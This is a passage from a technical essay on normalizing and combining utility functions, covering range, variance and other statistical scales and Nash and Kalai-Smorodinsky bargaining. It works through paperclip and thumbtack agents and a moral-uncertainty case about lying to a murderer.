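*Statistical normalization methods* illustrates this with Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. Her other 99% is in a form of utilitarianism on which value can range only from that of ten billion lives of agony to that of ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, the lie is as bad under absolutism as a fall from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony is under utilitarianism.

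Suppose that a happy life counts as 1, a life of agony counts as −1, and Sophie's lie would save four people. The utilitarian range is 20 billion, so saving them is worth 4/20,000,000,000, or 0.0000000002 of a point. Multiplying this by her 0.99 credence in utilitarianism barely changes it. The lie also carries an expected loss of 0.01 of a point under absolutism, which is about fifty million times as large, so Sophie is not permitted to lie. On these assumptions, lying becomes permissible only when her credence in absolutism falls below about one in five billion.

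The thumbtack agent resembles Sophie's absolutist theory. It sorts the eight options into two groups of four and cares only which group an option is in. The paperclip agent ranks one option highest, one lowest and the other six equally in between. The agents have opposite preferences on seven pairs: A against B, C, D or H, and H against E, F or G. The merged agent agrees with the thumbtack agent on six of these pairs and with the paperclip agent only on A against H, even though the weights favour the paperclip agent 60-40.

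### What a defender can say

In the running example, the result isn't obviously unfair. Option B leaves the paperclip agent halfway up its scale, while A leaves the thumbtack agent at the bottom of its own. An agent that recognizes only success and failure has no middle outcome to settle for, so one can see B as the available compromise.

This defence is less convincing for Sophie, who gives up her family. A defender might add that equal ranges are a fair way to count utilities, whether or not they describe how the utilities really compare. Then Sophie need not believe that her lie would be as bad as ten billion lives of agony. But she is still not allowed to tell it, so the verdict is as hard to accept as before. Treating people as if they had equal capacities for well-being also seems more natural than treating moral theories that way, since theories have no well-being.

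Lockhart's own version gives a better verdict, because it takes the range over the actions available in the situation. If Sophie can only lie or tell the truth, the better action scores 1 and the worse scores 0 on each theory, so lying has an expected score of 0.99 and telling the truth 0.01. But whenever two theories disagree about a choice between two actions, this version picks the action favoured by the more probable theory, however much is at stake, just as My Favourite Theory does.

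Another version leaves out options that no one should choose. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) takes each person's range only over Pareto optimal outcomes, including gambles. It notes that Arrow called the ordinary zero-one sum "extremely unsatisfactory" because such irrelevant options can affect it. In the running example, this version removes H, so the paperclip agent's range shrinks to 50 to 100, *r* falls to 5, and A wins by 0.60 to 0.40. Only A, B and the equivalents of B remain, so the agent with the larger weight decides the outcome, just as in a choice between two actions.

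The redundancy axiom is still the strongest support for the original rule, and it conflicts directly with the objection. The objector points out that most of Sophie's options lie near the middle of the utilitarian scale. Under the axiom, their exact positions cannot matter if gambles between the extremes could reproduce those options for both theories. Someone who rejects the verdict about Sophie must therefore give up this axiom or one of the others. For moral uncertainty, the axiom seems easier to give up than the judgment that she may lie. It is more appealing in a merger, where the agents are bargaining over what they can obtain and a redundant option offers them nothing new.

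### When utility has no limit

We stipulated that Sophie's utilitarianism has limits of ten billion lives. If we raise both limits a thousandfold, saving her family is worth a thousandth as much on the normalized scale, and a credence of one in five trillion in absolutism is enough to forbid the lie. As we keep raising the limits, the normalized value of saving any given number of people shrinks towards zero, so any nonzero credence in absolutism, however small, is eventually enough. Without any limit, the range is infinite and the formula no longer works.

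An agent that values every additional paperclip equally would have the same problem if there were no limit to the number of paperclips. It would lose all influence over any choice with finite stakes when merged with an agent whose utility function is bounded. If both agents' utilities were unbounded, the exchange rate would be one infinite range divided by another, and the agents' preferences wouldn't determine its value. Counting up to some large number *N* of each product gives a rate of 1, while counting up to *N* paperclips and 2*N* thumbtacks gives one half.

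The theorems exclude this case by assumption. Dhillon uses a finite set of options, which always has a best and a worst member. Brandl requires utilities to be bounded but doesn't require a best option to exist. If an agent's utilities approach 100 without ever reaching it, Brandl's rule uses 100 as the top of the range. Aziz says computer scientists normalize partly because there is little hope of proving useful guarantees about total welfare when utilities are unbounded.

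Real agents could use physical limits instead, as in the example with ten tonnes of each ore. The scale then depends on what they expect to own. If they found another hundred tonnes of the first ore, the most they could make would be 340 paperclips or 140 thumbtacks. The exchange rate would rise from 1 to about 2.4 paperclips per thumbtack, although neither agent's preferences had changed.

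## Giving every agent the same variance, and other statistical scales

The range rule fails for unlimited utilities because it uses only the two extremes. A scale based on how an agent's utilities spread over all its options can work without a best or a worst one. The leading example is variance normalization. It needs a measure over options, which gives each option a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. If the agent's average utility under this measure is *m*, then

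variance = average of (utility − m)².

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which has the same units as the utilities. Variance normalization divides each agent's utilities by their standard deviation, so that each agent's utilities have a variance of 1. Statisticians do the same with z-scores when they compare marks from two different exams.

Suppose an agent can make any number of paperclips, and the measure gives probability 1/2 to making one, 1/4 to making two, 1/8 to making three, and so on. No option is best, but the average is two paperclips and the standard deviation is about 1.4. As MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), an unbounded function can have a finite variance if the probabilities of extreme values fall quickly enough. If these options instead had utilities of 1.5, 1.5², 1.5³ and so on, the average would be 3 but the variance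 would be infinite, and the agent would again lose all influence over ordinary choices.

In the running example, suppose each of the eight options has probability 1/8. This choice matters because adding a duplicate of an option can change the variance. The paperclip agent's utilities average 50. A and H are each 50 away from that average and the other six options equal it, so the variance is (50² + 50²)/8, or 625, and the standard deviation is 25. The thumbtack agent's utilities average 5, and every option is 5 away from that average, so the standard deviation is 5. The exchange rate *r* is 25/5, or 5. The merged agent picks A, which scores 60, over B, which scores 50.

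Under range normalization, the thumbtack agent could secure B with any weight above one third. Now it would need more than half, because A and B would tie at equal weights.

The rate fell because the thumbtack agent gives every option either its highest or its lowest utility. For a given range, the standard deviation is largest when half the options are at the top and half at the bottom, so dividing by it shrinks such an agent's utilities the most. After variance normalization, the thumbtack agent's utilities span 2 units and the paperclip agent's span 4.

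William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord make the main case for this rule in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They wanted a scale that would stop theories with only two verdicts from dominating, as Sophie's absolutism did under equal ranges. Equalizing variance does this to some extent, but so does equalizing either of two other measures of spread that they introduce. One is the mean absolute deviation from the median, which is the average distance between an option's utility and the middle utility. The other is the mean absolute difference, which is the average gap in utility between two options drawn independently. They couldn't choose among the three using their intuitions about particular cases, so they turned to a principle they call equal say, which holds that two equally probable theories should have equal influence over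 decisions. They define equal influence in two ways, and each leads to a different set of scales.

### Influence as distance from indifference

A theory that rates all options the same never affects a decision. If we multiply any theory's ratings by 0.1, then by 0.01, and so on, they get closer to being equal. So we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest function that rates all options the same. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine that every theory starts out indifferent among the options, with the same amount of credit to spend on moving away from indifference.

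With two options, we can plot each function as a point, with its value for the first option on the horizontal axis and its value for the second on the vertical axis. The indifferent functions form a diagonal line. A function with values −4 and 1 is about 3.54 from the nearest point on that line, (−1.5, −1.5), where both options have the function's average value. A function with values 3 and 4 is only about 0.71 from the line, so it has a fifth as much influence until we rescale it.

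The same works for any number of options. Call the number of options *n*, their utilities u₁ to uₙ, and the average utility *m*.

1. An indifferent function gives every option the same value, *c*. Its squared Euclidean distance from the agent's function is the sum of (uᵢ − c)² over all the options.
2. Write uᵢ − c as (uᵢ − m) + (m − c). When we square this and add up the results, the cross terms come to 2(m − c) times the sum of the deviations from the average. That sum is zero, so the squared distance equals the sum of (uᵢ − m)² plus n(m − c)².
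3. Only the second part depends on *c*, and it is smallest when c = m. The nearest indifferent function therefore gives every option the average value.
4. What remains is the sum of (uᵢ − m)², which is *n* times the variance. The distance is its square root, or √n times the standard deviation.

The proof in the appendix to *Statistical normalization methods* omits the factor √n, so it treats the distance as equal to the standard deviation. The slip is harmless because *n* is the same for every agent choosing among the same options, so agents still have equal say in this sense exactly when their variances are equal. In the running example, the distances are about 70.7 and 14.1, and their ratio is still 5.

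The l1 distance, an alternative to Euclidean distance, adds up the absolute differences between two functions, option by option. If more options have utilities above *c* than below it, raising *c* slightly shortens more gaps than it lengthens, so the total is smallest when *c* is the median. This smallest total is *n* times the mean absolute deviation from the median, so equal say requires making that deviation equal for every agent.

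The l-infinity distance is the largest difference for any single option. It is smallest when *c* is halfway between the best and worst utilities, where it equals half the range. The argument that was supposed to improve on range normalization therefore also supports it if we choose this distance.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that Euclidean distance is "not obviously correct" here. They say in its favour that it is the only distance in this family that treats all directions in the space equally, so that rotating the space changes nothing. It is unclear why this should matter to the agents, because each axis stands for an option and a rotation replaces the options with blends of them that nobody can choose. Relabelling the options has an obvious meaning and should make no difference, but all three distances meet that requirement, so it does not favour the Euclidean one.

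A theorem in voting theory seems at first to offer a better reason for giving every agent the same variance. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015) proves that, with four or more options, only one smooth measure of the distance between two agents' preferences meets two natural conditions, apart from a choice of unit. The first is that if Alice's preferences gradually change into Betty's by the shortest route, and both preferred one gamble to another at the start, Alice must go on preferring it all the way. The second is that relabelling the options changes no distances. To compute the measure, we shift and scale each agent's utilities so that they sum to zero and their squares sum to 1, which gives every agent the same variance, and then take the angle between the results. With three options the theorem fails, because a measure built on equal ranges also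 meets both conditions.

However, this distance compares only the directions of two agents' preferences, not their strengths. Durand and colleagues stress that their theorem has no implications for comparing utilities between agents. In their example, a change from one candidate to another raises the first agent's scaled utility by 0.71 and lowers the second's by 0.35, and they deny that the gain can be weighed against the loss. The theorem shows that the standard deviation is the natural unit for one purpose, but using it to trade one agent's utility against another's needs a further argument.

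### Influence as voting power

In voting theory, a voter's power is the probability that their vote decides the election, assuming that every combination of the others' votes is equally likely. Unlike a voter, a moral theory can be given any degree of credence, so MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord ask what happens if we add a tiny amount of credence to one theory.

Suppose that all the person's other credences together rank option B above option A by a gap *g*, while the theory prefers A by an amount *d*. If we give the theory a small extra credence *p*, the overall ranking of A and B reverses when

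p × d > (1 − p) × g.

For very small *p*, this means *g* must be less than about p × d. We don't know *g*, but if its probability density near zero is *f*, the chance of a reversal is about f × p × d. Doubling the difference a theory assigns between A and B therefore doubles its chance of changing the decision between them.

To extend this from one pair to all decisions, the theorem makes three assumptions of ignorance:

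- Relabelling the options does not change the probabilities of different overall scores. Each option in a decision is then equally likely to be the favourite before the theory receives its extra credence, and *f* is the same for every pair.
- The probability density of the overall scores is positive almost everywhere. This prevents *f* from being zero.
- Whether an option is available is independent of which other options are available. Each pair then counts in proportion to the product of its two options' probabilities.

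Two technical assumptions ensure that the densities exist and that the averages are finite.

A decision may involve more than two options, but the chance that a tiny credence affects a choice among three or more at once is of order *p*², which becomes negligible as *p* shrinks. So we can add up the chances for each pair of options. The total is proportional to the average value of *d*, which is the mean absolute difference. To give every theory the same chance of changing the decision, we must therefore equalize their mean absolute differences.

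MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it also matters how much a theory gains from changing a decision. Under utilitarianism, much less is at stake in whether someone gets a pinprick than in whether a million people die. A theory gains *d* from a reversal, so its expected gain is about f × p × d × d. Adding this up over pairs gives the average squared difference, which is always twice the variance. (For the paperclip agent, the average squared difference is 1,250 and the variance is 625.) Giving every theory the same expected gain therefore requires giving them all the same variance.

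Later summaries sometimes mix up these results. Treutlein writes that equal variances make all players equally likely to change the chosen option, but it is equal mean absolute differences that do this. *Moral Uncertainty* presents both definitions of equal say as leading to variance and omits the versions of the arguments that lead to other scales.

In the running example, the paperclip agent's mean absolute difference is 21.875 and the thumbtack agent's is 5, so equal chances give a rate of 4.375, close to the rate of 5 for equal gains. At a rate of 5, the thumbtack agent would be about 14% more likely per unit of weight to change a decision than the paperclip agent, but the paperclip agent would gain more on average when it changed one.

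It is hard to choose a unit for counting gains, because the size of *d* depends on the scale we are trying to find. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord require gains to be measured on the same scale that settles decisions. This requirement is natural, but it affects the answer. If we instead measured each agent's gain as a share of its range, the paperclip agent's expected gain would be proportional to 625/100 times the multiplier applied to its utilities, and the thumbtack agent's to 25/10 times its own multiplier. The expected gains would be equal when the thumbtack agent's multiplier was 2.5 times the paperclip agent's, so *r* would be 2.5. The theorem identifies the only scale that equalizes gains measured on that same scale, so someone who already had another way to measure gains could reject that scale.

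The ignorance assumptions, which Treutlein calls relatively strong, also suit moral uncertainty better than a merger. They describe someone who has no idea how the other theories they give credence to will rank the options. The paperclip and thumbtack agents already know each other's utilities, and at a rate of 5 and weights of 60-40, the thumbtack agent knows the result will be A. Its influence per unit of weight equals the paperclip agent's only when we average over other rivals it might have met.

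### From a random choice to the best one

Mean-max normalization scales utilities so that the distance between an agent's average utility and its highest is the same for every agent. Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the problem with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, found this rule the most appealing. An agent can expect its average utility if something chooses at random, and it gets the maximum if it chooses for itself. In a sense, an agent's whole job is to move the outcome from random to best, and the rule counts that achievement equally for everyone. The same distance is also the most utility that an agent would give up to learn its own goals if it didn't know them, since otherwise it could only choose at random.

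Armstrong saw no comparable role for the minimum. He thought a scale based on the worst outcome might encourage extortion, although he accepted that the range has the best formal properties of these scales.

In the running example, the paperclip agent's best option is 50 above its average and the thumbtack agent's is 5 above, so *r* is 10 and B wins. Mean-min normalization, which is equivalent to Amartya Sen's suggestion when everyone has the same options, also gives an *r* of 10 here.

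Mean-max and mean-min normalization can give very different results when an agent's average is closer to one extreme. Suppose there are ten equally probable options. The first agent assigns 0 to option X and 10 to everything else, and the second assigns 10 to X and 0 to everything else. The first agent's average is 9, which is 1 below its maximum, while the second's is 1, which is 9 below. Under mean-max normalization, choosing X over another option lowers the first agent's utility by 10 units and raises the second's by about 1.1, so the merged agent would choose X only if the second agent's weight was above 0.9. Under mean-min normalization, any weight above 0.1 would be enough. Normalizing by the range, the variance, the mean absolute difference or the deviation from the median scales both agents equally, so the agent with the larger weight gets the outcome it prefers.

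MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject both rules for this reason. They see no case for treating rare and extremely good outcomes differently from rare and extremely bad ones. Armstrong's account suggests a reason to do so, since agents that choose for themselves aim at the best outcome and not the worst. But it's hard to see why this should favour the first agent so heavily. A random choice already gives that agent what it wants nine times out of ten, so it has little to gain from taking control, and mean-max normalization magnifies its preferences because that gain is small.

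Armstrong himself later questioned using a random choice as the baseline. It is unclear what choosing at random means, since an AI might select among outcomes at random or produce random outputs, which are more likely to spell a short command than a long one. A random choice also includes options that every agent would reject. He proposed replacing this baseline with the random dictator, a lottery whose winner chooses for everyone.

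In the 60-40 draw described earlier, the paperclip agent expects 80 and the thumbtack agent expects 4. Their best outcomes are 20 and 6 above those expectations, so the rate falls from 10 to 20/6, or about 3.3, and A wins.

This baseline removes options such as H, which neither agent would choose under the agreed tie-break, but it counts the agents' weights twice. With two agents, each falls short of its best outcome only when the other wins the draw, so an agent with more weight has a smaller expected shortfall. Dividing by that shortfall scales up its utilities, and the weights then scale them up again. This squares the ratio of the weights, so 60-40 counts as 2.25 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, and 90-10 counts as 81 to 1. Armstrong noticed the double counting and considered several fixes, but they all made the result jump when some agent's weight approached zero or two agents' goals became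 identical. An even draw would avoid the double counting and give a rate of 5 in the running example, but an agent with almost no weight would then affect the baseline as much as any other.

### How much depends on the choice of scale

The table shows what each scale does in the running example. A unit is the number that the rule divides an agent's utilities by. Option A scores 60 in every case.

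| Scale | Paperclip agent's unit | Thumbtack agent's unit | Rate *r* | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the median | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | A |
| Random dictator to best, 60-40 draw | 20 | 6 | 3.33 | 43.3 | A |
| Mean absolute difference | 21.875 | 5 | 4.375 | 47.5 | A |
| Variance (standard deviation) | 25 | 5 | 5 | 50 | A |
| Mean to maximum | 50 | 5 | 10 | 70 | B |
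| Minimum to mean | 50 | 5 | 10 | 70 | B |
| Range | 100 | 10 | 10 | 70 | B |

The rates differ by a factor of four, and the decision changes at a rate of 7.5. Three of these scales (deviation from the median, variance and range) define an agent's say as its distance from indifference but measure that distance differently, so the choice of measure is enough to reverse the decision.

In fact they belong to a continuous family. Raise each difference between two functions to some power *q*, add the results, and take the *q*-th root. A power of 1 gives the l1 distance, a power of 2 gives Euclidean distance, and as *q* grows the largest difference dominates until we reach l-infinity. In the running example, the nearest indifferent function is the midpoint for both agents. Two of the paperclip agent's options lie 50 away from it, and all eight of the thumbtack agent's lie 5 away. The rate is therefore

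r = (2 × 50^q)^(1/q) / (8 × 5^q)^(1/q) = 10 × 4^(−1/q).

This comes to 2.5, 5 and 10 for the three named distances. It is about 7.1 at *q* = 4, where the merged agent picks A, and about 7.6 at *q* = 5, where the merged agent picks B. The idea of equal say gives no reason to prefer one power over another, although the three named cases are simpler than the rest.

The choice of scale matters here because the two agents spread their utilities differently. *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (Armstrong, 2017) considers functions that can be rescaled to take the same values in a different order. Suppose the thumbtack agent had assigned 10 to B, 0 to A and 5 to the other six options. Its utilities would be a tenth of the paperclip agent's, in a different order. Apart from the random dictator rule, which depends on what the other agent would choose, every scale in the table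 would give a rate of 10, and B would win under all of them.

Armstrong argues that a weighted sum on this common scale is also the right answer for someone unsure which of the two functions describes their values. We can treat the two as a single function and suppose that the person is unsure which option leads to which outcome, a kind of uncertainty that expected utility theory already handles. A commenter suspected that matching up the options differently would give a different answer, but Armstrong replied that every matching gives the same one. Still, the argument depends on the assumption that two functions with the same pattern of values have the same amount at stake, and Jevons's example of the two minds shows how a sceptic could deny this.

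With only two options, any two theories that disagree fit this description. So if we apply any of the scales in the table except the random dictator rule to that choice alone, the more probable theory wins, as it does under Lockhart's version of the range rule. Gustafsson's objection to My Favourite Theory therefore also applies to variance normalization when it is used this way.

The scales differ much more when an agent has a few extreme options, and this affects the case that counted against equal ranges. In that case, Sophie can save four people by lying, and she has 1% credence in absolutism and 99% in utilitarianism. If half of all options involve lying, the absolutist theory's standard deviation is half the gap between a lie and the truth, so the expected loss from lying is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 normalized units. The expected gain from saving four lives is 0.99 × 4 divided by utilitarianism's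 standard deviation. She may lie only if that standard deviation is below 198 lives.

Now suppose that utilitarianism rates nearly all options about the same, and that the measure gives a small probability, split evenly, to the two extremes of ten billion lives. Because the variance squares each deviation, the standard deviation is ten billion times the square root of that probability. It stays below 198 only if the probability is less than about one in 2.5 quadrillion. If the extremes are more likely than that, Sophie must tell the truth and lose her family, as she did under equal ranges.

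Deviation from the median doesn't square the differences, so the utilitarian unit is now ten billion times the probability itself, while the absolutist theory's unit is again half the gap. Sophie may therefore lie as long as the extremes have a probability below about one in 50 million. The mean absolute difference gives a limit of about one in 100 million. All three scales protect her better than the range does. But if the reason for abandoning the range is to protect her from a theory with only two verdicts, it is a stronger reason to choose either of these last two scales than to choose variance.

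## Bargaining to an outcome instead of normalizing

With every scale described so far, the exchange rate comes first and determines the outcome. In bargaining theory, the agents first choose a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto optimal outcomes. Their choice depends on how much each of them gains over its fallback, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. Anyone who needs an exchange rate can then calculate it from the chosen point.

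Suppose that without a merger the paperclip agent can expect 60 and the thumbtack agent 3, perhaps because they would fight. Option A is worth 0 to the thumbtack agent and option B is worth 50 to the paperclip agent, so each option leaves one of them below its fallback. (Normalized sums can have such results, which is Treutlein's main reason for preferring bargaining solutions.) But the agents can agree on a lottery. If it selects B with probability *q* and A otherwise, their expected utilities are

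paperclip agent: 100 − 50q

thumbtack agent: 10q.

The paperclip agent gains from any *q* below 0.8 and the thumbtack agent from any *q* above 0.3. Every value in between is Pareto optimal, so the agents need another principle to choose one.

### Nash's axioms

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that only one solution satisfies four conditions. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) states them roughly as follows.

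1. Scale invariance: rescaling an agent's utility function does not change the chosen outcome.
2. Pareto optimality: no available outcome is better for one agent and at least as good for the others.
3. Symmetry: if the agents are in identical positions, they end up with the same utility.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an outcome that the agents would not have chosen makes no difference.

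The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the agents' gains over their fallbacks. In the running example, the product is

(40 − 50q) × (10q − 3).

The product of the two agents' gains is zero at *q* = 0.3 and at *q* = 0.8, and it peaks halfway between them. The agents therefore choose B with probability 0.55 and A with probability 0.45. The paperclip agent expects 72.5, a gain of 12.5, and the thumbtack agent expects 5.5, a gain of 2.5.

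Rescaling the thumbtack agent's function *u* to *au* + *b* doesn't change the bargaining outcome. The agent's fallback *d* becomes *ad* + *b*, so its gain becomes *a*(*u* − *d*). The constant *b* cancels out, and *a* multiplies the product by the same amount for every outcome. If *a* is 10, every product rises tenfold, the best from 31.25 to 312.5, and *q* is still 0.55. In the weighted sum, the same change moved the merged agent from A to B.

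A short argument shows why the axioms select the outcome with the largest product of gains. Scale invariance allows the paperclip agent's gains to be measured in units of 12.5 and the thumbtack agent's in units of 2.5, so that each agent gains 1 at the Nash solution. No available outcome then has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, mixing a little of it with the Nash solution would raise the product above its maximum of 1. If every outcome with gains adding up to 2 or less were available, the agents would be in identical positions, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality each would gain 1. By the fourth axiom, the solution stays the same when the outcomes that aren't really available are removed.

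Treutlein describes another argument for the Nash solution, based on a model of the haggling. Two agents take turns making offers, and after each refusal there is a small chance that the talks collapse. As that chance approaches zero, their agreement approaches the Nash solution.

### Equal shares of the largest possible gain

The fourth axiom is the most disputed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention Luce and Raiffa's suggestion that an agent's aspirations may depend on the most it could get. Removing its best outcomes might then weaken its bargaining position, even if nobody expected to choose them.

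In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced this axiom with the requirement that an agent not end up worse off when new outcomes raise the most it could get and leave the other agent's maximum unchanged. Their solution gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the running example, the paperclip agent can gain at most 25, reaching 85, before the thumbtack agent prefers its fallback. The thumbtack agent can gain at most 5, reaching 8. At *q* = 0.55 each receives half of its largest gain, so the two solutions coincide.

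Treutlein instead defines the largest gain by each agent's best outcome, whether or not the other would accept it. The largest gains are then 40 and 7, and *q* falls slightly to 0.53.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions no longer agree if we remove some outcomes. Suppose a technical limit prevents the agents from giving B a probability above 0.55. The original Nash solution is still available, so it doesn't change. But the thumbtack agent's largest possible gain falls from 5 to 2.5, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now sets *q* at about 0.47, which gives that agent an expected utility of 4.7 instead of 5.5. Someone who regards the lost outcomes as bargaining chips will find this reasonable, since the thumbtack agent can no longer offer to give them up.

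Treutlein favours the Nash solution. He argues that splitting the gains equally makes sense for something like money, which has the same value to both sides, but not for arbitrary utility functions. He also considers a case where two of three agents share a goal, and one unit of extra utility has to be divided between that goal and the third agent's. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each goal half, while Nash gives two thirds to the shared goal. Treutlein thinks the Nash split is right because two agents hold that goal, but the drawback is that an agent might do better by splitting itself into copies.

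### Strength belongs in one place

A modified version of Nash's solution removes the advantage of splitting. It raises each agent's gain to an exponent before multiplying, and the exponents add up to 1. If an agent with exponent 0.6 splits into two copies with exponent 0.3 each, the product is unchanged.

If the agents' fallbacks already reflect their relative strength, using these powers to represent it counts it twice. In the running example, the fallbacks of 60 and 3 reflect the paperclip agent's better odds if they are what the agents expect from a war. The ordinary Nash solution gives the paperclip agent 72.5, and would give it 77.5 if it were stronger still, with a fallback of 70. Adding powers of 0.6 and 0.4 to the original fallbacks changes the solution to an even lottery between A and B, which gives the paperclip agent 75 and the thumbtack agent 5.

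The same warning applies to Alexander's 60-40 mix. A weighted sum ignores fallbacks, so only the weights can reflect each side's odds of winning a war. If the agents instead bargain from a fallback based on those odds, they should start with equal bargaining powers unless they differ in some other way that matters, perhaps in patience. In models with alternating offers, the less patient agent gets a worse deal.

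### The exchange rate implied by a bargain

Between A and B, each extra thumbtack unit means 5 fewer paperclip units. The bargained lottery can maximize a weighted sum only if A and B have the same weighted sum, so *r* must be 5 with equal weights and 7.5 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, as before.

Dividing the gains, 12.5 by 2.5, also gives 5. Where the product of the gains is largest, a small move along the frontier that raises one gain by 1% must lower the other by 1%, so the ratio of the gains equals the rate at which the agents can trade. The Nash solution therefore implies a common scale on which both agents have gained the same amount, though it doesn't require one to begin with.

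A more general formula connects the weights in Harsanyi's sum to the powers in Nash's product. For any Pareto optimal outcome at which every agent gains,

power of an agent = (its weight × its gain) / (sum of weight × gain over all agents).

Here the weights apply to the original utilities, so they include the exchange rate. With weights in the ratio 1 to 5, gains of 12.5 and 2.5 give equal powers. The even lottery's gains of 15 and 2 give powers of 0.6 and 0.4. *Unifying Bargaining* extends the connections to the Shapley value and the CoCo value, two rules for dividing what people earn by working together, and presents proofs that both are equivalent to the Nash solution.

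When the frontier is curved, the implied rate depends on the bargain. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total number of units they spend on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, and his utility is √(2 × Alice's spending on it) + √(2 × Bob's spending on it). If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is about 3.16.

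With this fallback, Alice moves about 1.85 units to Bob's goal under the Nash solution, and Bob moves about 3.15 to hers. Alice ends up with a utility of 11.31 and Bob with 3.84. The ratio of her gain to his is about 1.92, so a successor that counts each unit of Bob's utility as 1.92 of Alice's would choose the same division. If Alice's fallback had been 11, this rate would have been about 1.80, even with the same preferences. A sceptic about common scales can accept such a rate because it only describes the terms of a deal.

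### All the cake or none

In the running example, the implied rate doesn't determine what the successor should do. At equal weights and a rate of 5, A, B and every lottery between them score 50. The successor always picks B if the rate is slightly higher and A if it is slightly lower.

This happens whenever two agents' utilities are linear in a single resource. Suppose ten cakes are to be shared, and each agent values every cake it gets equally. If the first agent gets *x* cakes, the weighted score is

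w₁x + r·w₂(10 − x).

No choice of weights makes five cakes each the only best division, because each cake moved from one agent to the other changes the score by the same amount. If w₁ is larger than r·w₂, the first agent gets all ten, and if it is smaller, the second does. If they are equal, the successor is indifferent among all the divisions, and even a tiny difference in delivery costs could send every cake to one side.

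One remedy is for the agents to bargain over a probability distribution over weights, draw from it once, and build a successor with the weights drawn. In the running example, they would have a 55% chance of building a successor that trades at a rate above 5 and picks B, and a 45% chance of building one that trades at a rate below 5 and picks A. Before the draw, their expected utilities are 72.5 and 5.5, as the Nash solution requires.

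The agents should hold the draw before they build the successor, because an agent that strictly preferred a lottery between A and B to either one outright would violate expected utility theory, whereas each successor the draw could select obeys it. The loser of the draw will want to back out, so the agents must be unable to do so once they know the result.

The all-or-nothing outcome may be less unfair than it looks. An agent whose utility is linear in cakes has no reason to prefer five for certain to an even chance of ten. It may even do better under the indifferent sum. Suppose each bag of flour makes two cakes for one agent or one for the other, and a coin flip decides which agent has the advantage. Each agent expects 0.75 cakes per bag if they always split the flour equally, but 1 if all the flour goes to whoever has the advantage.

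### What control over the other agent is worth

Armstrong tried to keep the weighted sum but make it reflect power. His mutual worth solution, from *Gains from trade* (2013), gives each agent a score of 0 for its fallback and 1 for what it would get if it controlled the other agent's decisions. The agents then maximize the plain sum of these scores.

His example is a republic that spans a galaxy and a slug that may own one leaf. The republic could gain at most a leaf by controlling the slug, so a leaf counts as a full point for the republic. The slug could gain a whole galaxy, so a leaf counts as only a tiny fraction of a point for the slug. The republic's preferences therefore dominate the sum almost completely.

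In the running example, full control would bring the paperclip agent 100, a gain of 40, and the thumbtack agent 10, a gain of 7. The rate is therefore 40/7, or about 5.7. On the new scale, B scores −0.25 for the paperclip agent and 1 for the thumbtack agent, so it has the higher total, 0.75 against about 0.57 for A. But B leaves the paperclip agent 10 units below its fallback. The agents could restrict themselves to outcomes that both like at least as much as the fallback, but they would then set *q* at 0.8, which gives the thumbtack agent the entire gain.

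Armstrong argued that risking a loss is a good bet for an agent that doesn't know whom it will meet. On this scale, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same score *h*. The mutual worth solution gives them *x* and *y*, which have the largest sum available, so x + y is at least 2h. An agent equally likely to be on either side of a deal therefore expects (x + y)/2, which is at least *h*.

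A commenter objected that the scale changes from one deal to the next. A point might be worth a leaf in one encounter and a galaxy in another, so an agent that averages its points is not averaging anything it cares about. Armstrong replied that an agent could meet both sides of a deal at either scale, but agreed that a proper answer needs assumptions about which partners it will meet.

Dai gave two examples in the comments that make the solution look worse. If Alice and Carol both have utilities linear in a resource and Alice owns slightly more of it, Alice has slightly less to gain from Carol than Carol has from her. Each unit therefore counts for slightly more when Alice has it, and she gets everything. In the other example, Alice and Bob own one unit each, and Bob hardly cares about getting a second. Because his largest possible gain is so small, the normalization magnifies it, and he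 ends up with 1.9 of the two units. Under the Nash solution both would keep what they had, since no transfer benefits both.

### Bargaining between moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply Nash's bargaining solution to moral uncertainty by treating moral theories as bargainers and a person's credence in each theory as its bargaining power. Theories don't literally negotiate, so nothing determines what happens if they fail to agree. One suggestion is a fallback that gives each theory the score of its worst available option, even though no single option may be that bad for every theory.

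Suppose there are only two options, and each theory prefers a different one. With this fallback, if the first theory's favourite has probability *λ*, the theories gain *λ* and 1 − λ as fractions of their ranges. With credence *p* in the first theory, the person maximizes

λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p),

which is largest at λ = p. The result is the random dictator lottery described earlier, which ignores how much either theory has at stake.

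A third option can change this. In the earlier case with options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), the Nash solution is the middle one for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7. Moving from the middle option towards the first, the second theory loses 7/3 units for each unit the first theory gains. This raises the product only if p/(1 − p) is greater than 7/3, so p must be above 0.7.

Maximizing the sum of range-normalized utilities also selects the middle option for exactly these credences, so bargaining is not the only method that leads to this compromise. The two methods differ outside that interval. At a credence of 0.8, maximizing the sum selects the first option with certainty, while the Nash solution gives it a probability of one third and the middle option two thirds.

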